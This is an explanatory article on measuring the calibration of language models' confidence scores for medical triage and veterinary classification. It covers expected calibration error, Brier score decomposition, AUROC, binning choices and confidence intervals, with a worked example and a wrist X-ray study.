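# Calibration and overconfidence of language models' confidence scores in medical and veterinary classification

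## What a confidence score is and what calibration means

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100) that accompanies an answer and gives the chance that the answer is correct. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and the model's actual accuracy. Suppose a language model reads a new hospital patient's intake note and returns "not an emergency, 95% confident", and a nurse must decide whether to read the note or leave the patient in the ordinary queue. If about 95 in 100 notes with that label and score come from patients who can wait, the nurse knows roughly the risk of not reading the note. If the share is nearer 75 in 100, a nurse who relies on the score will leave far more emergencies in the queue than expected. Veterinary clinics face the same decision when a model sorts their records.

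### Where the number comes from

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. To classify a record, a user writes a prompt that contains the record and the allowed labels and asks for one of them. The surrounding software either takes the most probable token every time or draws one at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. The chosen token is added to the text and the model computes new probabilities, repeating the process until the label is complete. This produces only a label, so researchers need a separate method to get a confidence score, and they mostly use one of three.

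The easiest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. The score the model writes in response is its stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized" or "self-reported" confidence. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, collected stated confidence on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, using a prompt that required an answer and a score together. The model generates a score such as "0.95" the same way it generates any other text. Nothing in this process checks how often the model was right on similar cases, so any match between the score and the model's accuracy has to come from training.

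Token probability is the probability a model internally assigns to the word or letter it outputs as its answer. Interfaces usually report it as a natural logarithm, which the user has to convert back. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google tutorial, gives an example in which a model must label a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as Positive, Negative or Neutral. In the illustrative output, the logarithms are −0.0214 for Neutral, −4.8219 for Positive and −5.6293 for Negative, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. These add up to 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 went to tokens that are not labels.

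That leftover can be much larger. Suppose a triage prompt offers A for "emergency" and B for "not an emergency", and the model puts 0.57 on B, 0.03 on A and 0.40 on other openings such as "The". A raw score of 0.57 looks like hesitation between the two labels, when in fact the model favours B over A by 19 to 1. Normalisation removes the distortion by dividing the chosen label's probability by the total for all the allowed labels:

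normalised score of label y = P(y) / (sum of P(y′) over every allowed label y′)

In this example, that gives 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95. If a label has several tokens, P(y) is the product of their probabilities, which is one reason to identify the options by letter.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured the effect of normalisation on five open models. With Gemma 3 4B, on yes/no reading questions, the raw scores separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.457, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the normalised scores did so fairly well (0.788). With GLM-4 9B, normalisation changed almost nothing. For free-text answers, which have no short list of labels, Xie and colleagues ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the normalised probability of "Yes" as the confidence score.

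Token probability is less useful as a confidence score when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The probability of the final letter depends on all the text before it, so once the model has written that the patient can wait, the letter B has a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning was weak.

Answer consistency avoids this problem by starting afresh on each run. The user runs the same record ten times, for example, and takes the share of runs that give the same answer, so nine out of ten for "not an emergency" gives a score of 0.9. If the model answers with only a letter, sampled in proportion to its probabilities, many runs would just reproduce the normalised token probability with much more computation. If the model reasons first, the runs can diverge early and end at different labels, so their agreement provides information that the last token's probability does not.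 The runs need some randomness, because at temperature 0 nearly all of them agree and every record scores close to 1. Xie and colleagues object to the computation required, and consider repeated sampling a particularly poor fit for models whose training has already pushed their probabilities towards the extremes. A model that misreads a record the same way in all ten runs also gets a score of 1 for it.

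Users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can obtain all three kinds of score. Users of closed models can always ask for stated confidence and can repeat a run as often as they are willing to pay for, but token probabilities are less available. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of October 2026, developers must leave token probabilities out of their requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The same rule applies to temperature, so users of the two stronger models can repeat a run but cannot choose how much the runs vary.

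Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, but later models seem not to provide them. A post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reproduces an error message indicating that they are unavailable for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In another post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Both are users' reports, and Google may have changed this since. Anthropic's Chinese-language page on using Claude through OpenAI's SDK, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the token probability field as always empty.

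Tahermazandarani and colleagues could compare stated confidence with token probability for only four of their five models. They had to leave out GPT-5, which was the most accurate of the five on the original questions.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1,

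where the upright bar means "given that". Take all the answers with a score of c, and the share of them that are right should be c. In their example, of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be correct.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A nurse who finds that one 95% answer was wrong has learned almost nothing about calibration, since a calibrated model gets 5 in every 100 such answers wrong. Calibration also depends on the population of cases. A model that is well calibrated at a suburban clinic can be poorly calibrated at a referral hospital, even with the same prompt and settings, because the patients differ. Researchers can't compute the true probability that an answer with a given score is correct from a finite set of cases, so they group answers with similar scores and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average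 of those gaps, weighted by group size.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. Suppose model A classifies 90 of 100 records correctly and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.99, while model B classifies 60 correctly and gives every answer 0.60. Model B is less accurate, but its scores are perfectly calibrated because they match the share of answers it gets right.

Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their level, and it is a different property from calibration. Suppose Model C gets 80 of 100 records right and gives every answer a score of 0.80. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help find the 20 errors. Model D also gets 80 right, but it gives each right answer 0.99 and each wrong one 0.95. Its scores average 0.98, which is far too high for 80% accuracy, but a nurse who rechecked every answer scored below 0.97 would catch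 all 20 errors.

The task determines whether discrimination or calibration matters more. A nurse needs only discrimination to sort notes from least to most certain, but needs calibration to estimate how many emergencies remain among the notes nobody read.

A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, either on average or within a group of answers, and underconfident when its confidence is lower. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found both on their unaltered questions. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, had an average stated confidence of 0.987 but got only 49.8% of the answers right. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 0.809 and 82.8% of answers right.

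But a model whose average confidence matches its accuracy can still be miscalibrated at individual scores. Suppose a model gives half its answers a score of 0.95, of which 85% are right, and the other half 0.55, of which 65% are right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. If a nurse accepts only the 0.95 answers without checking them, 15% of those will be wrong, three times the 5% that the score implies.

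### What makes a classification high-stakes

A wrong "emergency" label on a triage note takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, while a wrong "not an emergency" label can lead to a patient's death. Accuracy and calibration don't distinguish between these errors, because both treat an answer as simply correct or incorrect.

The serious class is often rare as well, so summary figures can look good even when a model misses it. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how J. P. Finley reported in 1884 that more than 95% of a set of experimental tornado forecasts had been correct. Critics soon objected to the measure. Tornadoes are so rare that a forecaster who never predicts one will be right nearly every time. Similarly, if 2 in 100 patients are emergencies, a model that labels every note "not an emergency, 98% confident" misses every emergency, even though it is 98% accurate and perfectly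 calibrated.

Overconfidence does harm when people use the confidence score to decide which answers to check. Guo and colleagues proposed that an automated diagnosis system should hand control to a doctor when its confidence is low. Under such a rule, a doctor sees a wrong answer scored at 0.60 and can correct it, but a wrong answer scored at 0.95 goes through without review.

### From weather forecasts to language models

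Meteorologists faced these problems first. Murphy (1998) notes in *The early history of probability forecasts* that some weather forecasts gave probabilities or odds more than 200 years ago, although historians long credited W. E. Cooke's 1906 work with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, introduced a measure based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome, now called the Brier score. He also compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast chance was below 0.20 and half the time when it was 0.80 or more, so the forecaster was badly overconfident when forecasting high chances of rain. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. He added that forecasts can match observed frequencies without being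 useful, since the most useful ones are near 0 and 1. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, which gave evaluators very large sets of forecasts to check.

Research from 2005 had found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Calibration became a pressing concern in machine learning in 2017, when Guo and colleagues compared an older network, the 5-layer LeNet, with a newer one, the 110-layer ResNet. On small photographs in 100 categories, ResNet was more accurate, but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for LeNet.

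In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic studied calibration in language models that judge their own answers. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, even in difficult question sets. The format mattered a great deal, since replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

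They also had a model answer a question freely, showed it that answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as the score. Without worked examples in the prompt, these scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. Adding examples made them reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were then right considerably more often than the model's answers overall.

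Those results date from 2022, and nearly all of them come from models trained only to predict text. When Kadavath and colleagues briefly tried a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the responses people prefer, its raw scores looked badly miscalibrated. Xie and colleagues point out that nearly all modern language models go through reinforcement learning as their last stage of training. On seven general (non-medical) tasks, the five open models they tested still discriminated fairly well, with average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. But GLM-4 9B's gap was at most 0.09 on all four classification tasks, and it was miscalibrated mainly when it had to judge its own free-text answers.

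## How calibration is measured: a worked example

Suppose a language model sorts 200 patient notes into "emergency" and "not an emergency" and states a confidence score with each answer. Doctors later establish the correct label for every note. Invented results for such a test might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
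| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| All (mean 0.895) | 200 | 152 | 0.76 | 0.135 |

The model's accuracy is 152/200 = 0.76. Its mean confidence is (100 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.60) / 200 = 0.895, so it is overconfident by 13.5 percentage points on average. The table has a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether it is right, which are the only inputs the standard measures need, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

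### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of answers. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The 200 answers give four points. The leftmost, at confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.60, is on the diagonal. The next, at 0.80 and 0.70, is 0.10 below it. The points at confidence 0.90 and 0.95 have accuracies of 0.75 and 0.80, so both are 0.15 below the diagonal. The points rise from left to right, so higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, but from the first point to the last, accuracy rises by only 0.20 while confidence rises by 0.35.

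Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents. Here the only point on the diagonal represents 10 answers, and the rightmost point represents 100. A reader who gave the four points equal weight would think the model better calibrated than it is. Many authors therefore draw a histogram of the scores underneath the diagram.

### Expected and maximum calibration error

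On the diagram, the ECE is the weighted average of the points' vertical distances from the diagonal. With each group of answers as a bin, the formula is:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

For the 200 answers this is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.135.

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. But a very small bin can determine the maximum, so a few answers can change it. If 4 of the 10 answers at 0.60 had been right instead of 6, it would have risen from 0.15 to 0.20.

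ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so an ECE of 0.135 could equally come from an underconfident model. Reporting mean confidence and accuracy alongside ECE shows the overall direction of the error. The absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE, and it equals the ECE only if no two bins have gaps in opposite directions. In this example, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.135, the same as the ECE, so the whole error is overconfidence.

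### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum over all N answers of (confidence − outcome)²

At a confidence of 0.95, each right answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each wrong one adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The 80 right and 20 wrong answers at that level add up to 18.25. The lower confidence levels add 12.60, 6.60 and 2.40, for a total of 39.85. Dividing by the 200 answers gives a score of 0.199. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave 0.5 would get 0.25.

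The squaring matters. Take a group of answers of which 80% are right, and let the model give all of them the score c. The average penalty is

0.8 × (1 − c)² + 0.2 × c² = 0.16 + (c − 0.8)²

which is lowest when c is exactly 0.8. Without the squares the average penalty would be 0.8 × (1 − c) + 0.2 × c = 0.8 − 0.6c, and the model would do best by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a measure strictly proper when only the true probability gives the best expected result. The Brier score has this property.

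Murphy's decomposition of 1973 splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration term − resolution

Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), here 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824, and doesn't depend on the confidence scores. It is greatest when half the answers are right and shrinks as accuracy moves towards 0 or 1, which makes Brier scores awkward for comparing models of different accuracy. A model that gets 95% of answers right and always says 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than 0.199, although its confidence scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

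The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps: 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.15² + 0.15 × 0.10² + 0.05 × 0² = 0.0195. It resembles the ECE, except that squaring gives large gaps more weight. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is confusing because a smaller value is better.

Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between each level's accuracy and the overall accuracy: 0.5 × 0.04² + 0.3 × 0.01² + 0.15 × 0.06² + 0.05 × 0.16² = 0.00265. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score, because levels with different accuracies help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The resolution here is about 1.5% of its maximum, 0.1824, which would require every answer at some levels to be right and every answer at the others to be wrong.

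The three terms combine to give 0.1824 + 0.0195 − 0.00265 = 0.199. The sum is exact because all the answers in a group have the same score. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) note in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* that the sum is no longer exact when scores vary continuously, and propose a replacement that compares the original Brier score with the score after an optimal correction. According to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), the two versions agree if each distinct score forms its own group and accuracy never falls as the score rises. Both conditions hold for the 200 answers.

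### AUROC

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as how often a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn wrong one. A tie counts as half.

The 152 right and 48 wrong answers form 152 × 48 = 7,296 pairs. Each of the 80 right answers at 0.95 beats the 28 wrong answers at lower levels, which makes 2,240 wins. The 45 right answers at 0.90 each beat 13 wrong ones, for another 585, and the 21 at 0.80 each beat 4, for another 84. That is 2,909 wins. A further 2,488 pairs tie. So

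AUROC = (2,909 + 0.5 × 2,488) / 7,296 = 0.569

which is only a little better than a coin flip.

A third of the pairs tie because the model uses only four scores. Real models often use about as few. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) counted the distinct confidence levels that nine models output on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no questions about biomedical research. The count ranged from 1 for GPT-5 nano to 13 for Llama 3.1 70B. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, all pairs tie and its AUROC is 0.5, however accurate it is.

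AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

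Medical papers also use the word for a different comparison. The AUROC of 0.91 that Van Calster and colleagues report for ADNEX measures how well the model's probabilities separate malignant tumours from benign ones, whereas the 0.569 above measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

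### The same answers at a constant 0.76

Suppose someone replaces all 200 scores with 0.76, the model's overall accuracy. All the predictions then fall into one bin whose confidence equals its accuracy, so the ECE is 0. The table compares this with a more careful correction that replaces each score with the accuracy of the predictions that had that score, so 0.95 becomes 0.80, 0.90 becomes 0.75 and 0.80 becomes 0.70.

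| Measure | Original scores | Every score 0.76 | Each level at its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.895 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ECE | 0.135 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.199 | 0.182 | 0.180 |
| AUROC | 0.569 | 0.5 | 0.569 |

Both corrections have a perfect ECE, but the constant score loses the little information the original scores contained. This loss changes the Brier score only from 0.180 to 0.182, which few readers would notice. AUROC shows the loss clearly, which is why *CALIBER* (2026) reports it together with ECE and the Brier score.

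A model with a perfect ECE may still make errors that are easy to predict. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a score of 0.8. 80% of the answers are right, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. Anyone who read the answers could find this pattern, but adjusting the scores alone could not reveal it, because every answer has the same score.

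### How the choice of bins changes the ECE

With only four distinct scores, predictions can simply be grouped by score. Token probabilities can take almost any value, so researchers have to put nearby scores into bins, and the result depends on the bins they choose. For a long time, they usually used fifteen bins of equal width. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) and *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) both use ten.

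Merging the levels in the example would leave its ECE at 0.135, because no level is underconfident. The choice of bins would matter if 57 of the 60 answers at 0.90 had been right, instead of 45. That level would then be underconfident by 0.05, while the 0.95 level would still be overconfident by 0.15. Guo and colleagues use bins that include their upper edge, so 0.90 goes into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, separate from 0.95, and the ECE is 0.105. If the bins include their lower edge instead, 0.90 and 0.95 share the top bin, their errors partly cancel, and the same answers give an ECE of 0.075.

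Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) describe this cancellation, which can hide large errors, in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that with unlimited data a binned calibration error is never larger than the true one, and they construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also measured an image classifier, VGG16, after recalibration. With the usual 15 bins, its calibration error (in a version that squares the gaps) was about 0.02. Finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

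Reliability diagrams have the same weakness. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different pictures. Their own method sorts the answers by score and chooses the bins automatically, merging neighbours wherever accuracy would otherwise fall as confidence rises. In the 200 answers, accuracy rises at every step, so the method merges nothing.

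Equal-width bins also work poorly when scores bunch near 1, because most of them hold few or no answers. With ten bins, six are empty in the example and one holds half the answers. Nixon and colleagues' adaptive calibration error instead uses bins with equal numbers of answers, which makes the bins narrower where scores are dense. It is also calculated separately for each class and then averaged. In their tests on image classifiers, changing the number of bins affected the ranking of correction methods much less when the bins held equal numbers of answers.

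Equal-count bins can separate answers that have the same stated confidence. Four bins of 50 would split the 0.95 group in two and put 10 of the 60 answers at 0.90 in a bin with lower scores. Which 10 would depend only on the order of the file. Using one group per distinct score, as in the first table, avoids this and is the better choice whenever a model uses only a few scores.

### Calibration error by chance

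Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains 10 answers, each with a confidence of 0.9. On average 9 will be right, but exactly 9 will be right only 39% of the time. All 10 will be right 35% of the time and 8 will be right 19% of the time, and in both cases accuracy differs from confidence by 0.10. Over many such bins the average absolute gap is 0.07, even though the model has no calibration error. With 100 answers in each bin, it would be about 0.024.

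The ECE adds up the absolute sizes of the gaps, so these chance gaps accumulate instead of cancelling. If the model in the example were perfectly calibrated at all four levels, its ECE on 200 answers would still average about 0.032. The observed 0.135 is too far above that for chance to explain the overconfidence. An ECE of 0.04 on the same 200 notes would be little evidence of miscalibration.

The same reasoning applies to each point of the reliability diagram. In at least 95% of samples, a calibrated model would get 90 to 99 of the 100 answers at 0.95 confidence right. For the 60 answers at 0.90, the range is 49 to 58. The observed counts of 80 and 45 are well outside these ranges. At 0.80 the range is 19 to 28 of 30, so the observed 21 could be due to chance. At 0.60 it is 3 to 9 of 10, so that point is hardly evidence of good calibration, even though it is the only one exactly on the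 diagonal. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw such ranges as a band around the diagonal so readers can see which points need an explanation.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied the problem by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They gave a perfectly calibrated model the confidence distribution of a real image classifier, drew samples of 200, and computed the ECE with 15 equal-width bins a million times. The estimates were consistently well above the true value of zero. This upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it makes good models look more alike and can mislead anyone comparing corrections such as temperature scaling. Choosing among three correction methods by the usual ECE gave the best method for only 3 of ten image classifiers. Choosing by a less biased version, which uses as many equal-count bins as possible without accuracy falling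 from one bin to the next, gave the best method for 7.

An older method, from meteorology, estimates how much of each gap is due to chance and subtracts it. For squared gaps, the amount to subtract is accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (answers in bin − 1). In the example, this lowers the calibration term from 0.0195 to 0.0153. Roelofs and colleagues found that this estimator worked best for well-calibrated models and that their own worked best for models that are not well calibrated. This finding is somewhat hard to apply because nobody knows beforehand which kind of model they have.

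Too few bins hide calibration error and too many add noise, so the best number depends on the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives that the best number grows with the cube root of the number of answers, and that the bias in the estimated calibration error shrinks at the same rate. Halving the bias therefore takes about eight times as many answers, so a medical study with 300 cases would need about 2,400.

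Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the ECE from a finite sample without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence, because accuracy could jump up and down between scores that are very close together. They propose a measure without bins. It sorts the answers by score, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome, multiplies each difference by its neighbour's, and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, the products average zero. If it is overconfident around some score, neighbouring differences there tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it is close to that error when accuracy changes reasonably smoothly with confidence.

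### Confidence intervals

Most studies calculate their intervals with the bootstrap. In the example, a computer would draw 200 answers at random from the original 200, putting each one back before the next draw, so some would appear several times and others not at all. It would compute the measure on this new set, repeat the procedure 1,000 times, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Van Calster and colleagues used 1,000 such samples for every measure in their ovarian tumour study.

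Standard large-sample formulas give a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.19 for the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, and about 0.48 to 0.66 for the AUROC. A bootstrap should give similar intervals. The 200 answers are therefore enough to show that the model is overconfident, but not that its scores separate right from wrong answers better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). The precision of the AUROC is limited mainly by the small number of errors, 48. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, so the same number of notes would give a less precise AUROC.

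The ordinary bootstrap is less reliable for the ECE itself. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) found in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small. One reason is that the ECE can't be negative and chance pushes it above zero in practically every resample, so the interval for a perfectly calibrated model will usually exclude the correct value, 0. Sun and colleagues derive an interval that can include 0 and needs no resampling.

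Comparing two kinds of confidence score on the same answers calls for a paired bootstrap, which computes the calibration measure for both scores on each resample and records the difference. Separate intervals for the two scores can overlap even when the difference is clear, because the same hard cases affect both scores. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* uses a paired bootstrap to compare stated confidence with token probabilities.

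If the 200 answers came from 20 notes with ten runs each, the effective sample size would be much smaller than 200. Dey and colleagues point out that answers to the same prompt share its content and often make the same mistakes, so they treat prompts as the units of sampling. A bootstrap should likewise draw whole notes, with all their runs, or its intervals will be too narrow.

### Calibration of the chosen label and of each class

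The measures so far count each answer as right or wrong, regardless of which label the model chose. Kumar and colleagues call this top-label calibration because it concerns only the label the model ranked highest. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) describes it as the weakest notion of calibration in use.

Some authors use "top-label" for a stricter condition. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (2022) defines it by grouping answers that share both a score and a chosen label. Among answers scored 0.95, those labeled "emergency" must be right 95% of the time, and so must those labeled "not an emergency". *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) therefore fits a separate correction for each label the model can choose.

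Per-class, or class-wise, calibration compares the probability the model gave a class on every note, whether or not it chose that class, with how often that class was correct. With two labels, this only requires converting the model's confidence in its chosen label into the probability of an emergency. Sun, Sun and Geng explain that "emergency" at 0.95 means an emergency probability of 0.95, while "not an emergency" at 0.95 means 0.05. Among all notes with an emergency probability of 0.05, about 5% should be emergencies.

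With more labels, a single confidence score isn't enough. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. Top-label calibration covers only the 50%, but the doctor may care most about the 10%. To check the 10% as well, a researcher has to ask the model for every label's probability or read the token probabilities for all the labels.

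Overall and per-class measurements of calibration can differ widely. For an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Nixon and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.067 overall and 0.224 class by class. Some of that increase may be chance, since dividing a test set among many classes leaves few images in each. The same problem limits per-class results in medicine, where the class that matters most is often the rarest. Still, a good average can hide a badly calibrated rare class, and *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) recommends per-class evaluation particularly when classes are unbalanced.

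### What a study should report

Few developers report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include some.

At a minimum, a study should report how it obtained the scores and the number of answers and errors. The method matters because stated confidence and token probabilities from the same model can differ in calibration. If the scores take few values, a table like the first one above, with the number of answers and correct answers at each score, lets readers recompute every measure. For continuous scores, a reliability diagram with the count in each bin and a file of scores and outcomes serve the same purpose. The study should also report accuracy, mean confidence,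 ECE with the binning rule, the Brier score and AUROC, each with an interval and a note on whether the resampling drew answers or whole cases. It should report the same figures for any class that is dangerous to miss, even if the intervals are wide.

For models that predict a medical outcome, Van Calster and colleagues consider four items essential: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities separately for patients with and without the condition, and a measure of clinical utility, which weighs missed cases against false alarms. They include clinical utility because, in their view, good discrimination and calibration alone do not justify using a model for decisions about patients.

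## Wrist X-rays: what the spread and peak of confidence scores reveal

A confidence distribution shows how often a model gave each score. Unlike ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, it can be plotted without knowing which answers were right, so judging calibration by its shape is risky. In a study of children's wrist X-rays, the three models produced three different patterns of scores, although all performed close to chance.

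Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on wrist X-rays from the University Hospital Graz. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 on model versions from 2024, so the results don't describe current models. The test set contained 2,298 images from 1,000 children. Half the children had a fracture, and 1,009 of the images showed one. Each model received one image at a time, at temperature 0, and returned a yes/no label, up to three boxes marking the fracture, and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A child counted as having a fracture if the model answered "yes" for any of their images.

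GPT-4o classified 49.9% of the children correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.6%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o correctly identified 85% of the children with fractures but only 14% of those without. Claude correctly identified 29% of the children with fractures and 70% of those without. A conventional image classifier that Haupt and colleagues trained on X-rays of the other children in the collection was right 82.1% of the time.

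The confidence scores were no better than the labels:

| Model | Pattern of scores | Mean when right | Mean when wrong | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | High for most "yes" answers, low for most "no" answers | 56.1 | 65.4 | 0.493 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Median 90 for "yes", 95 for "no" | 79.0 | 79.2 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90 for 99.4% of images | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.518 |

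To calculate the AUROC for fracture, the researchers converted each confidence score into a fracture score. They divided the confidence by 100 for a "yes" and subtracted that result from 1 for a "no". Nearly every "yes" from Gemini therefore became 0.90 and nearly every "no" became 0.10. With only two values, the AUROC is the average of the share of fractures labelled "yes" and the share of normal images labelled "no". Gemini's 0.518 therefore means that its labels were very slightly better than chance. It does not measure whether Gemini's confidence could identify its own errors. The confidence scores could not have done this, because only about 14 images got a score other than 90. Whether Gemini was right or wrong on those 14, the AUROC for right against wrong answers would have stayed within 0.01 of 0.5.

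Haupt and colleagues describe Claude's scores as lying in a narrow, high range, which fits the medians but not the means. With medians of 90 and 95, at least half of all the scores were 90 or more, so the rest must have averaged 68 or less to bring the overall mean down to about 79. Claude evidently gave quite a few low scores, and they were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

### The chance of a fracture or the chance of being right

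GPT-4o's scores have a different problem, which is that their meaning is ambiguous. The prompt asked for a confidence score for the yes/no prediction, and a score of 10 beside a "no" could mean either a 10% chance that the wrist is fractured, which is a confident "no", or a 10% chance that the "no" is right. The second reading makes little sense, because the answer should then have been "yes", and the first fits GPT-4o's pattern better. However, the conversion to fracture scores assumed the second reading, so it turned a "no" at 10 into a fracture score of 0.90.

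The AUROC would have been near 0.5 on either reading, because GPT-4o's scores mostly repeated its labels and the labels were no better than chance. But the reading does affect calibration. As a hypothetical example, suppose GPT-4o had answered "yes" at random for 63.5% of the images and "no" for the rest, with a score of 90 for every "yes" and 10 for every "no". About 48% of its answers would have been right. If the scores are chances of being right, they average 61, which is about 12 points too high. If they are chances of a fracture, a score of 10 means 90% confidence in "no", so every answer has a confidence of 90, which is about 42 points too high.

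The distribution's shape also depends on how we interpret the scores. At face value, these invented scores are about as widely spread as scores can be, with one clump at 10 and another at 90, but converting them to confidence in the chosen label produces a single spike at 90.

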